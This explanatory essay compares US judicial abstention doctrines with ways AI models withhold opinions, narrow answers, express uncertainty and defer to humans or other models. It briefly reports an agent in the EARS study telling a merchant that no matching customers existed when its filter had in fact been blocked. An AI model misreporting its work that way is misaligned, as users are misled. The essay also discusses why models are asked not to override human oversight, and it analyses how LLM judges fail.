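Lack of competence can stop being a reason to decline as methods improve. Roberts thought that judges had no reliable way to measure unfairness in a map, but Kagan thought that computers had given them one. Lack of competence also supports leaving a question to another body only if that body is likely to do better, which is doubtful when its members benefit from getting the answer wrong.

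The last justification is that a ruling would reduce public trust in the court. Justice Felix Frankfurter made this argument in his dissent in *Baker*, warning that a court without money or soldiers depends on public confidence and would lose it by entering political fights. His fear proved exaggerated. Legislatures across the country redrew their districts, and the rule that districts should have roughly equal populations now has little opposition. A court that abstains to protect its reputation also has a stake in the decision, so outsiders have reason to examine that decision more closely.

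Under any of these justifications, the decider may know the answer, so a confidence threshold cannot identify these cases. Roberts conceded that extreme partisan maps produce results that "reasonably seem unjust". A civil servant may be sure that a minister's policy will fail and tell the minister so in private, but still keep quiet in public.

### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives different instructions for different kinds of question (OpenAI, 2025). A model asked whether the Earth is flat should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally set out the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights violations are an exception, and the model should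 state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It should also avoid "false neutrality" on questions with no valid opposing view, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists two later updates, which mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do.

OpenAI asks its models to withhold opinions on contested questions, but not information about them. It says a model steers the user if it hides relevant facts, emphasises them selectively or refuses to engage with a controversial topic. If someone asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, a good answer covers the 1989 protests and massacre. Politely changing the subject is a violation, and so is giving an accurate account of the square's ceremonial history that omits the massacre. OpenAI also classes it as "lying by omission" to deliberately withhold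 information that would materially change what the user believes.

All three justifications for judicial restraint have counterparts in OpenAI's documents. A user who asks whether to break up with a boyfriend should get help thinking it through, because the choice is the user's (authority). A user who asks whether to buy a company's shares should get general information and a suggestion to consult a licensed professional (competence). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as "anchors for trust and predictability".

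In the same article, OpenAI comes closest to comparing itself to a judge. It says that if it trained its models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", a role it wants to avoid. The article also argues that greater intelligence would not remove the problem, since intelligence alone does not settle which values should take priority.

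Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules to guide its Claude models. In its summary of Claude's constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic explains that rules can work badly in situations their writers did not foresee, so it reserves absolute prohibitions for a few very dangerous activities. It wants Claude to show skill and sensitivity "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement", and leaves the details to the full document. The summary also commits Claude to high standards of honesty and to speaking frankly to users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Hiding facts to seem neutral would be hard to reconcile with either commitment.

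Anthropic does tell Claude to let someone else decide on one subject, the oversight of Claude itself. Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, and should put this ahead of its own ethical conclusions, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. A model's confidence that it is right is therefore a poor reason to let it overrule the people checking it.

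Neither company's document proves how its models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and researchers measure political even-handedness separately.

A model can also withhold an opinion in a misleading way. When a user asks whether ChatGPT believes in affirmative action, one OpenAI-approved answer begins "I don't have any opinions on that". It is unclear whether a language model has opinions in the human sense, but it may well favour one side consistently when made to choose. If so, a user could take the disclaimer to mean that the model has no leaning. "I don't take sides on this" would be safer, because it describes what the model is doing without implying anything about what it would otherwise have said. Similarly, judges who dismiss a case as a political question don't claim to have no view of it.

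### Reasons for a model to hold back

A single model advises far more people than any human adviser could. Suppose 50 million voters seek advice on a referendum, and the adviser's opinion changes one vote in a hundred. If the voters consult thousands of people whose views are evenly split, the changes roughly cancel out. If they all consult one model that favours "yes", 500,000 votes move in the same direction. Nobody elected the model, and most of those voters would not know how many others got the same advice.

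Those users also disagree about values. Two people can accept the same evidence on how euthanasia laws work and reach opposite conclusions, because one prioritises personal choice and the other the protection of life. A model that announced a conclusion would favour one of those priorities for everybody. OpenAI similarly describes an assistant's purpose as "to assist humanity, not to shape it", though it admits that this leaves models neutral on some matters that people find morally wrong.

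A model that withholds its opinion can still influence users through the order in which it presents the arguments, or through how well it makes each one. Users can discount a stated opinion, but a slight bias in an apparently balanced summary is much harder to notice. Developers who tell a model to withhold its opinions therefore also need to check whether its summaries treat both sides equally well.

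### Objections to the comparison with courts

No constitution bars a chatbot from deciding moral and political questions. Rehnquist could point to the word "sole" in the clause on impeachments, which the Supreme Court cannot amend, whereas a developer has only rules that it wrote itself. OpenAI likens the Model Spec to a written constitution together with case law, but it can amend the document whenever it likes.

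The argument from authority is also weaker for a model because its opinions aren't binding. A court that rules on an electoral map takes the decision away from the legislature. People who hear a chatbot's opinion on euthanasia can still decide for themselves, as they can when a friend tells them how he plans to vote. The case for reticence therefore has to rest mainly on how many people one model influences, so it is weaker for a small specialised model than for one that half a country consults. It is also weaker when a user asks outright for an opinion to test their own reasoning, since that person is less likely to adopt the answer unexamined.

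Another objection is that developers are not neutral. Federal judges have life tenure and publish their reasons, whereas an AI company has investors, customers it does not want to offend, and an interest in influencing pending legislation. One of the Model Spec's three goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", and avoiding controversy can help a company do that. In January 2025 OpenAI removed a statement that AI models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper on the American economy. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025), the company said it was streamlining the paper and that its other documents still called for objectivity.

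A model's opinions could reflect its developer's interests, which is a good reason for it not to give them. Rehnquist reasoned similarly when he kept judges out of the process for removing judges. A chatbot should be especially careful about giving opinions on whether governments should regulate the company that made it. OpenAI does say its models should write a critique of OpenAI on request. But the developer also decides which questions count as contested, and the same bias can affect that choice. The Model Spec treats slavery as settled and euthanasia as open, which few readers today would dispute. In 1850, a company that followed prevailing opinion in the United States could have listed slavery as open. A standard based on human rights avoids that mistake only if people agree on what those rights are, and both sides of the euthanasia debate appeal to human rights.

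Publishing the standard helps, because outsiders can then object to particular classifications, as they can with a judicial opinion. It helps less when a business builds its own product on the model, because the business can instruct the model to favour one side, which a litigant cannot do with a judge. OpenAI's rules, for example, let a business instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI has promised not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own product, ChatGPT.

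The remaining objection is that presenting both sides can mislead, as it would if someone asked whether the federal income tax is constitutional. OpenAI's answer is to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, but these can conflict. A commenter quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong post about the first version of the document, suspected that popular opinion was deciding what counted as true. The post recommends that models separate empirical claims from value judgements instead of just presenting both sides.

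That separation would improve one of OpenAI's own examples. The sample answer to whether taxes on the wealthy should rise includes the points that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue" and that opponents fear they could discourage investment. Both statements are fair, but they leave out how much revenue a given increase would raise and how much investment it would probably deter. Economists have estimated both, and a model could give the range of estimates and explain why they differ. It could then leave the user to decide how much lost growth, if any, is worth accepting for a more equal distribution of income.

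Facts and values are not always so easy to separate. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* argues that it is naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be divorced from controversy. Someone has to choose which estimates to include, and whether to describe a tax by what it takes from the rich or by what it pays for. A model can reduce this problem by making the choice explicit. For example, it could explain that one study measures the effect on total investment and another the effect on wages, and that people who care most about poverty tend to find the second more relevant.

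## Giving a narrower answer instead of none

Suppose a pipe bursts in a rented flat, and the tenant asks a chatbot who has to pay for the repair. The model has too little information to choose between the landlord and the company that manages the building, but it has good reason to rule out the tenant. It could abstain, or it could answer "not you", which tells the tenant what matters most to them even though it doesn't settle who has to pay.

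American judges have a well-known list of ways to decide less, which comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's opinion in *Ashwander v. TVA* (1936). Some shareholders of the Alabama Power Company had sued to stop it from selling transmission lines to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency. They argued that the agency was exceeding the government's constitutional powers, and the Supreme Court held that it was not. Brandeis did not disagree, but he and three colleagues thought the Court should never have reached the question. He thought the shareholders should lose simply because they held about 1/340 of the company's preferred stock and had not shown that the sale endangered their property.

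### Brandeis's seven rules

Brandeis listed seven rules the Court had used to avoid constitutional questions, even in cases within its jurisdiction. *The Modes of Constitutional Analysis* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) separates the rules about whether to hear a case from the rules about how to handle the constitutional question in it.

| Rule | In plain words | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
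| 1 | Do not rule in a friendly lawsuit between parties who want the same result | Whether to hear the case |
| 2 | Do not rule on a constitutional question before it is necessary | Whether to hear the case |
| 5 | Do not rule for someone whom the law has not injured | Whether to hear the case |
| 6 | Do not rule for someone who has accepted the law's benefits | Whether to hear the case |
| 3 | Do not lay down a broader rule than the facts require | How much to decide |
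| 4 | Do not rule on the Constitution if another ground settles the case | How much to decide |
| 7 | If a fair reading of the statute avoids the constitutional doubt, adopt it | How much to decide |

Rule 2 corresponds to ripeness and rule 5 to standing. A court that applies rule 1, 2, 5 or 6 does not rule on the merits. Under rules 3, 4 and 7, it still decides who wins but settles as little constitutional law as it can.

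### Deciding on a smaller ground

Rule 4 is known as the last-resort rule. Carol Bond put toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a law that implements the international treaty on chemical weapons. Bond argued that Congress had no power to punish such a local crime, and that the law did not cover what she had done. The Congressional Research Service's *The Constitutional Avoidance Doctrine* (2022) explains that the Supreme Court considered the second argument first and agreed with it, so Bond won without the Court deciding the limits of Congress's power to carry out treaties.

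Under Rule 7, the constitutional-doubt canon, if a statute has two plausible readings and one would violate the Constitution, the court chooses the other. In the 1960s, American draft law exempted men who objected to war because of a "belief in a relation to a Supreme Being", but not those with "a merely personal moral code". Favouring believers in God might have been unconstitutional. In Daniel Seeger's case, the Court avoided that question by reading the exemption to cover any sincere belief that filled the same place in a person's life as God does in a believer's. A few years later it ruled for Elliott Welsh, who did not describe his beliefs as religious. The main opinion extended the exemption to purely ethical beliefs, even though the statute excluded personal moral codes.

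A court that reads a statute this freely is close to rewriting it. The Congressional Research Service notes in a companion piece that the Court has warned against "disingenuous evasion" and allows the canon only where an ordinary reading leaves more than one meaning. Welsh's case is hard to reconcile with that limit. In Bond's case, Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that she should win, but thought the law plainly covered her conduct and that his colleagues had rewritten it to avoid doing their job.

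Defenders of the canon reply that Congress can amend a statute the Court has misread but cannot overturn a constitutional ruling with an ordinary law. The law professor John Manning responds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Doctrine of Constitutional Avoidance*, that an amendment normally needs both houses of Congress and the president, so a reading that Congress would never have passed can survive because one of the three likes it. The defence therefore works best for a misreading that neither house nor the president wants to keep.

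A model can likewise answer an easier question than the one it received. The tenant asks who must pay for this pipe, and the model explains who usually pays for plumbing. The explanation may be accurate, but the tenant could take it as an answer about their own flat. A court's published opinion at least shows which question the court avoided, which is how Scalia could object. A model could also show what it left unanswered by saying, "This is the usual rule, and I can't tell whether your lease changes it."

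Users seldom notice such substitutions on their own. AI agents make many unstated choices when a task is loosely worded. In a study of 48 people doing data analysis, *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) found that participants rarely considered what else the agent could have done. They were less likely to rely on it too heavily when they saw the alternatives.

### How many cases and how much theory

The law professor Cass Sunstein developed the idea behind rule 3 into a theory of judicial minimalism. *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword* (Sunstein, 1996) separates a judge's choice of width, or how many cases the ruling covers, from the choice of depth, or how much theory the judge gives to support it. Suppose a city bans political signs on lawns but allows for-sale signs, and a homeowner challenges a fine.

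| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | This fine is invalid because the city allows for-sale signs of the same size. | This fine is invalid because voters need political speech to govern themselves. Other signs can wait for other cases. |
| Wide | No city may ban political signs on private lawns. | No government may ban political speech on private property, because voters need it to govern themselves. |

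Judges who disagree about why free speech matters can still agree on a narrow, shallow ruling, which decides only the case before them and doesn't settle that deeper disagreement. If they are wrong, the mistake affects fewer people, and legislators can keep debating everything the ruling leaves open.

The disadvantage is that narrow rulings give other people less guidance. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone complained in a letter that an opinion should guide future decisions rather than be like an excursion ticket, "good for this day and trip only". A city lawyer who reads the narrow, shallow ruling cannot tell whether the city could fix the problem by banning all signs. In *Problems With Minimalism*, Sunstein (2006) concedes that narrow rulings can severely burden whoever decides next, and may cause more errors instead of fewer.

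Sunstein replies in *Testing Minimalism* (2005) that related cases may differ in ways that matter, so minimalists accept some uncertainty to avoid settling them too early. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that denied benefits to married same-sex couples, but did not decide whether states could ban such marriages. In 2015 it ruled that they could not. In those two years many lower courts examined state bans directly, while couples in the states that kept their bans still could not marry there. Whether the delay was worth the harm to those couples depends on how much the Court learned from it.

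This objection has less force against a chatbot, because its answers set no precedent. If it gives one tenant a narrow answer about their flat, other tenants can still ask about theirs. But a landlord with 40 flats may reasonably want a general rule.

### Prediction sets

Developers can adjust how much a machine-learning model commits to. The model outputs a set of possible answers instead of one, and the developers choose how often the set must contain the right answer. Researchers call this rate "coverage", but they also use that word for a separate measure, how many questions a model answers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure.

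Suppose the developers have 99 past repair disputes with known outcomes and want sets that are right 90% of the time.

1. For each dispute, they take the probability that the model gave to the party who actually had to pay, and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
2. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and pick the 90th. Say it is 0.80.
3. For a new dispute, they include every party whose score is 0.80 or less, which means every party to whom the model gives a probability of at least 0.20.

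The method works because a new dispute from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the right answer's score has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. For a 95% rate, the developers use the 95th score instead. If that score is 0.92, they include every party with a probability of at least 0.08.

| What the model has | Landlord | Tenant | Management company | Set at 90% | Set at 95% |
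|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear lease | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Landlord | Landlord, tenant |
| A lease that omits shared pipes | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | Landlord, management company | All three |
| No lease | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | All three | All three |

The set widens as the model becomes less certain, from a full verdict in the first row to what amounts to abstention in the last. It also widens when the developers require a higher rate. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that better models need smaller sets for the same rate.

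As with a confidence threshold, the 90% is an average over many cases, but people often misread it as a guarantee about the particular set they are looking at. Even *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a 95% set containing two diseases means there is a 95% probability that the patient has one of them. Hullman and colleagues warn against that reading.

Sets of possible answers can still help people decide. In a preregistered trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), participants given sets that grew with the model's uncertainty made more accurate decisions than those given fixed-size sets with the same guarantee.

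How much a set helps depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares an expert who can recognise the right answer in a set with someone who picks from it at random. If two-party sets contain the right party 90% of the time, a housing lawyer who can recognise that party would be right 90% of the time, and someone guessing would be right 45% of the time. A plain set also doesn't show how likely each answer is. In the second row of the table, for example, the landlord is considerably more likely than the management company to have to pay, but the set only lists both.

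Sets can also be too large to use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets for cervical cell images reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) found that sets were often large in tutoring, where the right teaching strategy is unclear. Planning for the worst option in a large set could lead to worse decisions.

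### Less specific claims

Answering with a set works when developers can list the possible answers in advance. For open questions, a model can make a vaguer claim that is more likely to be true. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) automated this in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. They sampled 100 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and started with the most common group. They added the groups closest to it first. For example, if most answers dated Brexit to 2020, they would add "2019" before "2016". A second model wrote one sentence to cover every answer in the enlarged group. The researchers used held-out questions to determine how large the group had to be for a given accuracy.

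Jiang and colleagues' trained model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level of caution. At a middle level, it reduced "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994". At a higher level, it said he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". That sentence is useless, but the scoring did not penalise vagueness, so gains in accuracy on such a test partly reflect vaguer answers. Jiang and colleagues also tried prompting a small 2024 model to be less specific, and it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

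For longer answers, some methods delete doubtful claims, which can remove a premise but keep the conclusion that depends on it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) scores whole answers instead. At a chosen level of accuracy, this kept answers more useful than deleting claims did, especially when the claims depended on one another.

The best way to be less specific depends on what the user has to decide. "Either the landlord or the management company" is enough for a tenant who only wants to know whether to pay, but not for the management company, which still wouldn't know whether it has to pay.

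### Conditional answers

A model can also state the law precisely and leave a fact open: "If your lease makes you responsible for pipes inside the flat, you pay. If it doesn't, the landlord does." Suppose there is a 50% chance that the lease has such a clause, and the model is 95% sure of the result in each case. Answering only "you pay" or only "the landlord pays" has a 50% chance of being right, but the conditional answer has a 95% chance, and the tenant can check the lease. The model doesn't need to ask a clarifying question first, though the conditional answer doesn't help a tenant who has lost the lease.

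Three yes-or-no conditions produce eight possible cases, so a model should mention only the conditions that could change its answer. If none could, the model can give one answer and say that it holds whether or not the conditions are met. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract workers objected to government background checks. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects the privacy of personal information, and ruled that the checks were lawful anyway. Justice Scalia objected that lower courts still did not know whether the right existed. But the workers had a complete answer about the checks, and a chatbot's user, like them, usually needs only an answer to the question at hand.

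### Probabilities and hedges

A model can also give its answer with a probability, such as "70% likely to be the landlord". In an experiment with 184 people solving logic puzzles, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of decisions by about 20%.

The tests of stated confidence showed that models do not reliably report how confident they are, and words are no more reliable than numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that models hedge too little. Research cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often do not match a model's internal confidence.

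These errors matter because users respond to how certain the AI seems. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, though only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking it on the links between claims led people to check fewer outside sources. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that users reading a long answer still have to work out which of the uncertain parts deserve their attention.

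A hedged answer can also be an evasion. "Responsibility may depend on several factors" is true of almost any burst pipe, so a developer who counts only false statements would score it as a success. One check is to ask which possible answers the output rules out. "Not you" rules out one of three. Even the narrowest court ruling rules something out, because one side wins and the other has to comply. If the tenant would do the same thing with or without the model's answer, the model has in effect abstained, and it would be more honest to say "I can't tell without seeing your lease."

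## Sending the question to another decider

When a chatbot tells a tenant "I can't tell without seeing your lease," the tenant still needs someone to look at the lease. The chatbot defers if it abstains in this way and also passes the question to a named decider, such as a housing adviser who will review it.

American federal courts can leave whole lawsuits to state courts. Each state has its own courts, many disputes could go to either a state or a federal court, and a state's highest court has the final say on what that state's law means. The abstention doctrines, which govern when a federal court gives way, are named after Supreme Court cases.

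### Pausing a case under *Pullman*

In thinly populated parts of Texas, some trains had only one sleeping car, and the Pullman Company put a porter in charge of it instead of a conductor. The porters were Black and the conductors were white. The Texas Railroad Commission then banned sleeping cars without a conductor. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Pullman Co* (2020), the company, the railways and the porters argued in federal court that the order violated the Constitution and that Texas law gave the commission no power to issue it.

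In 1941 the Supreme Court sent the parties to the Texas courts to settle whether Texas law gave the commission the power to issue its order. If it did not, the order would be invalid and nobody would need to decide whether it was racially discriminatory. Justice Felix Frankfurter described himself and his colleagues as "outsiders without special competence in Texas law". The three lower-court judges knew that law well and had ruled against the commission, but he called even their view "a forecast rather than a determination", because the Texas Supreme Court could contradict it.

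Under *Pullman*, the federal court keeps the case open while the parties bring a new suit in state court. The U.S. Supreme Court settled what they can do afterwards in *England v. Louisiana State Board of Medical Examiners* (1964). In 1957 a group of chiropractors sued for the right to practise without the education that Louisiana required of doctors. A federal court paused the case so that Louisiana's courts could decide whether the requirement covered chiropractors. The chiropractors argued their constitutional claim there too and lost on both points. When they returned, the federal court dismissed their case because the state judges had already decided both questions.

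The Supreme Court allowed the parties to return to federal court. Justice Brennan wrote that people who properly choose a federal court cannot be made to accept a state court's ruling on their federal claims. A possible appeal to the Supreme Court is a poor substitute, because trial courts find the facts and claims often depend on those facts. A party can secure the right to return by telling the state court that it is describing its federal claims only so that the judges can interpret the state law in light of them. A party gives up that right if it freely argues those claims in state court and the court decides them.

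By then the case was nearly seven years old, and no federal court had ruled on the merits. Justice William Douglas, who had been on the Court that decided *Pullman*, wrote that he would have had much deeper doubts about that decision if he had known what it would become. He quoted another judge's complaint about cases that dragged on for eight or ten years, and noted that many people can hardly afford one lawsuit, let alone two. He also thought the new rule on reserving claims would trap people who did not know about it.

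Delay is especially harmful in cases about speech. In a 1967 case about a New York law on handbills, Justice Brennan wrote for the Court that the lower court should not have abstained. Someone who has to wait for the state courts may stay silent in the meantime, which is the harm the lawsuit was meant to prevent.

### Leaving a case to the state courts

*Younger v. Harris* (1971) concerns people already facing a state proceeding. California was prosecuting John Harris over leaflets he had handed out, and he asked a federal court to stop the prosecution, arguing that the law violated his right to free speech. The Supreme Court held that federal courts should not block a state prosecution except in extraordinary circumstances, such as when prosecutors act in bad faith. Federal courts usually dismiss such cases. The defendant can still raise the constitutional argument as a defence in state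 court, and can later ask a federal court to review a conviction.

The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, criticises *Younger* for turning away people who have suffered clear harm and whom Congress has given the right to sue in federal court. Unlike the parties in *Pullman*, these people already have a case in which a judge can hear their argument, though they must defend themselves against a prosecution to make it. The Supreme Court has also limited the doctrine, so a state case about the same subject is not enough to trigger it. The Federal Lawyer (2014) quotes the Court's list of proceedings that qualify: criminal prosecutions, civil enforcement actions, and cases involving orders that state courts need to do their work.

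*Burford v. Sun Oil* (1943) protects complicated state regulation. The Texas Railroad Commission, which also regulated oil, had given Burford permission to drill in a field where many owners drew from the same reservoir. Texas sent all challenges to such permits to the courts of one county so that the rulings would be consistent. Sun Oil went to federal court instead, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the federal court should have dismissed the case. Frankfurter, who had written *Pullman*, dissented. The National Health Law Program notes that *Burford* applies only if the state courts offer adequate and timely review.

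*Colorado River* (1976) deals with duplicate lawsuits. The federal government had sued about 1,000 water users in federal court over rights to rivers in Colorado, while a state court was deciding rights to the same water. Separate rulings could have given the same water to two people. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the federal suit but called this a rare exception, because federal courts have a "virtually unflagging obligation" to hear the cases Congress has given them. Normally both suits go ahead, and the first final judgment settles the matter.

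### Certifying a question

Certification is more direct than any of these doctrines. The federal court sends a written question of state law to the state's highest court, so the parties do not have to start a new lawsuit. *Scheehle v. Justices of the Supreme Court* cites a 1997 Supreme Court opinion for the observation that certification is now used where *Pullman* once dominated.

In 2016 DeRay Mckesson led a protest that blocked a highway in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Someone in the crowd threw a piece of concrete or a similar object, badly injuring a police officer, who sued Mckesson for negligence. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed. In *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether the First Amendment protected Mckesson, because it was unclear whether Louisiana law made protest leaders liable at all. The Court held that the appeals court should have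 asked Louisiana's highest court, a step called certification. The question was new and depended on moral and economic judgements that belong to the state, and the answer might have made it unnecessary to decide the constitutional question. But the Court added that unsettled state law alone does not require certification, which can prolong a dispute and make it more expensive.

Louisiana's court replied in March 2022, nearly 17 months later, that a protest leader could be liable on the facts the officer alleged, which was how the appeals court had first read the law. In March 2026, Jones (2026) wrote for the appeals court that "eight years of pretrial litigation are enough" and that the officer should have a jury trial. Certification caused only part of the delay, since the parties also disputed the First Amendment issues throughout.

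| Route | When it applies | Who decides next | The federal case | What the parties keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pullman* | The meaning of unclear state law could remove or change a constitutional question | State courts, in a new suit | Paused | The right to return with their federal claims |
| *Younger* | A state prosecution or similar proceeding is under way | The court hearing it | Usually dismissed | Their federal arguments, as a defence |
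| *Burford* | The state has a complex regulatory system with its own court review | The state's reviewing courts | Usually dismissed | Adequate and timely state review |
| *Colorado River* | A very similar state suit exists and the circumstances are exceptional | The court hearing that suit | Paused or dismissed | Their claims in the state suit |
| Certification | Unsettled state law could decide the case | The state's highest court | Waits for the answer | The same case in the same court |

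### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have their own version of these rules, in which a model learns which cases to hand to a human. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes the usual set-up of one model and one human. The developers need past cases with known answers and the human's decision in each.

For a case *x* with the right answer *y*, let *h(x)* be the model's answer and *m* the human's. The rule *r(x)* is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it does not, and *c* is the cost of asking the human, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The loss on each case is

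(1 − *r(x)*) × [*h(x)* ≠ *y*] + *r(x)* × ([*m* ≠ *y*] + *c*)

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Developers train *h* and *r* together to make the average loss as small as possible. (In practice they use a smoother formula that approximates this one, because training works by small adjustments and the brackets jump from 0 to 1.) The best rule is to hand a case over when the human's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than *c*.

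Suppose a model and a radiologist can both check a hospital's X-rays for fractures. On 100 past X-rays, the model was right 80 times and the radiologist 85 times.

| Type of X-ray | Number | Model right | Radiologist right | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, adult | 40 | 38 | 37 | −1 |
| Blurred | 20 | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| Child | 20 | 14 | 19 | +5 |
| Metal implant | 20 | 17 | 19 | +2 |

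If the radiologist has time for only 20 of the X-rays, a confidence threshold would send the blurred ones, because the model's confidence is lowest on those. The team would then get 79 right, one fewer than the model alone. If the children's X-rays were sent instead, the team would get 85 right. If the radiologist has time for 40, the team would get 84 right by sending the X-rays where the model's confidence is lowest (blurred and children's), and 87 by sending those where the radiologist is more accurate than the model (children's and implants). The blurred X-rays are hard for both the radiologist and the model, so they are best sent to a technician who can retake them.

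Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, so it picks the right cases to send to a human only if the human is about equally good at all of them. It can't account for a radiologist who is much better than the model at reading children's bones but no better at reading blurred images.

Training the model and the rule together can improve the team further. If the radiologist will read all the children's X-rays, the model does not need to be good at them. Suppose training this way lowers the model's score on children's X-rays from 14 to 10 but raises its score on blurred ones from 11 to 13. The model alone now gets only 78 right, but the team gets 89. However, the hospital is worse off than before whenever no radiologist is on duty. Developers can avoid this by keeping the model fixed and training only the rule, as some of the research cited in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026)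 does.

The rule also depends on which human it learned from. A replacement radiologist might be worse at children's X-rays, and the original one might improve with practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* has the system learn each decider's strengths as it assigns tasks, while keeping each decider's workload within a long-run limit.

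### Overloaded and overtrusting reviewers

If the system sends the radiologist 45 X-rays a day and the radiologist can read 40, the backlog grows by five a day and reaches a full day's work after eight days. A fixed *c* doesn't account for this backlog. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, each question that a language model defers joins a queue for the expert, and the penalty for deferring rises with the backlog. In the hospital, sending the radiologist an implant X-ray raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points, which is worth doing if *c* is 0.05 but not if a long queue raises *c* to 0.15. The children's X-rays, with a gain of 25 points, are still worth sending at 0.15.

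Tired people also make more mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes the human's expected accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled. It trains the system to maximise the team's accuracy within upper and lower limits on the human's workload.

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may simply agree with the machine and add nothing, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The model misreads six of the 20 children's X-rays. If the radiologist sees its readings first and accepts half of the wrong ones, the radiologist makes at least three errors instead of one, and much of the benefit of handing over the X-rays is lost. Many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even though they had gone to an investigator.

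One remedy is to hide the model's reading until the radiologist has recorded their own. This can lose information, because the model may have detected something the radiologist missed. To recover some of it, the radiologist can be shown the model's reading afterwards and asked to look again only where the two disagree.

### Models that escalate to other models

Developers often use language models to judge the output of other models, for example to pick the better of two answers. To save money, they can have a cheap judge decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to an expensive one. Researchers call this a cascade.

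A cascade works only if the two judges make different mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cheap judge called JEV with GPT-6 as the fallback. On the JudgeBench benchmark, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 15 of the same ones, so escalating every one of JEV's errors would still leave those 15. The paper also notes that a second judge that sees the first one's verdict has more information, but its errors then depend on the first judge's, which is the same problem the radiologist had.

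Different deciders sometimes make almost all the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) sampled 84 cases in which a version of JEV was confident and wrong, and took the median score from three language models on each. The median matched JEV's answer in 82 or all 84 cases, depending on the test conditions, so adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but a person would have to check because a cascade can't distinguish them.

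Confidence is also an unreliable trigger for escalation unless developers check it against human judgements. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) set a target of 85% agreement with humans. One method used GPT-4's stated confidence without adjusting it and accepted any judgement with a confidence above 85%. It missed the target in every run on two of the four datasets. A cascade of three open models, using a confidence score trained for the purpose, met the target more reliably than the other methods tested.

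Choosing among several answers is harder for an LLM judge than choosing between two, because higher confidence does not always mean more agreement with humans. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) has the judge first narrow the candidates to a prediction set, a short list that very probably contains the answer humans prefer. The judge then picks one answer from the list or abstains, in which case a stronger model can decide.

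### Agents that say why they abstain

*EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps online merchants analyse their shops. A coordinating model passes each request to a smaller specialist model, called a sub-agent. The sub-agents tended to answer every request. Privacy and compliance policies prevent one sub-agent from filtering customers by gender or age, but when a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, it searched for the tags "male" and "30-50 years old". It found no matches, and the assistant told the merchant that there were no such customers.

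The researchers trained the sub-agents to abstain with one of four reasons and a short explanation. Each reason points to a different next step.

| Reason | Example | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|
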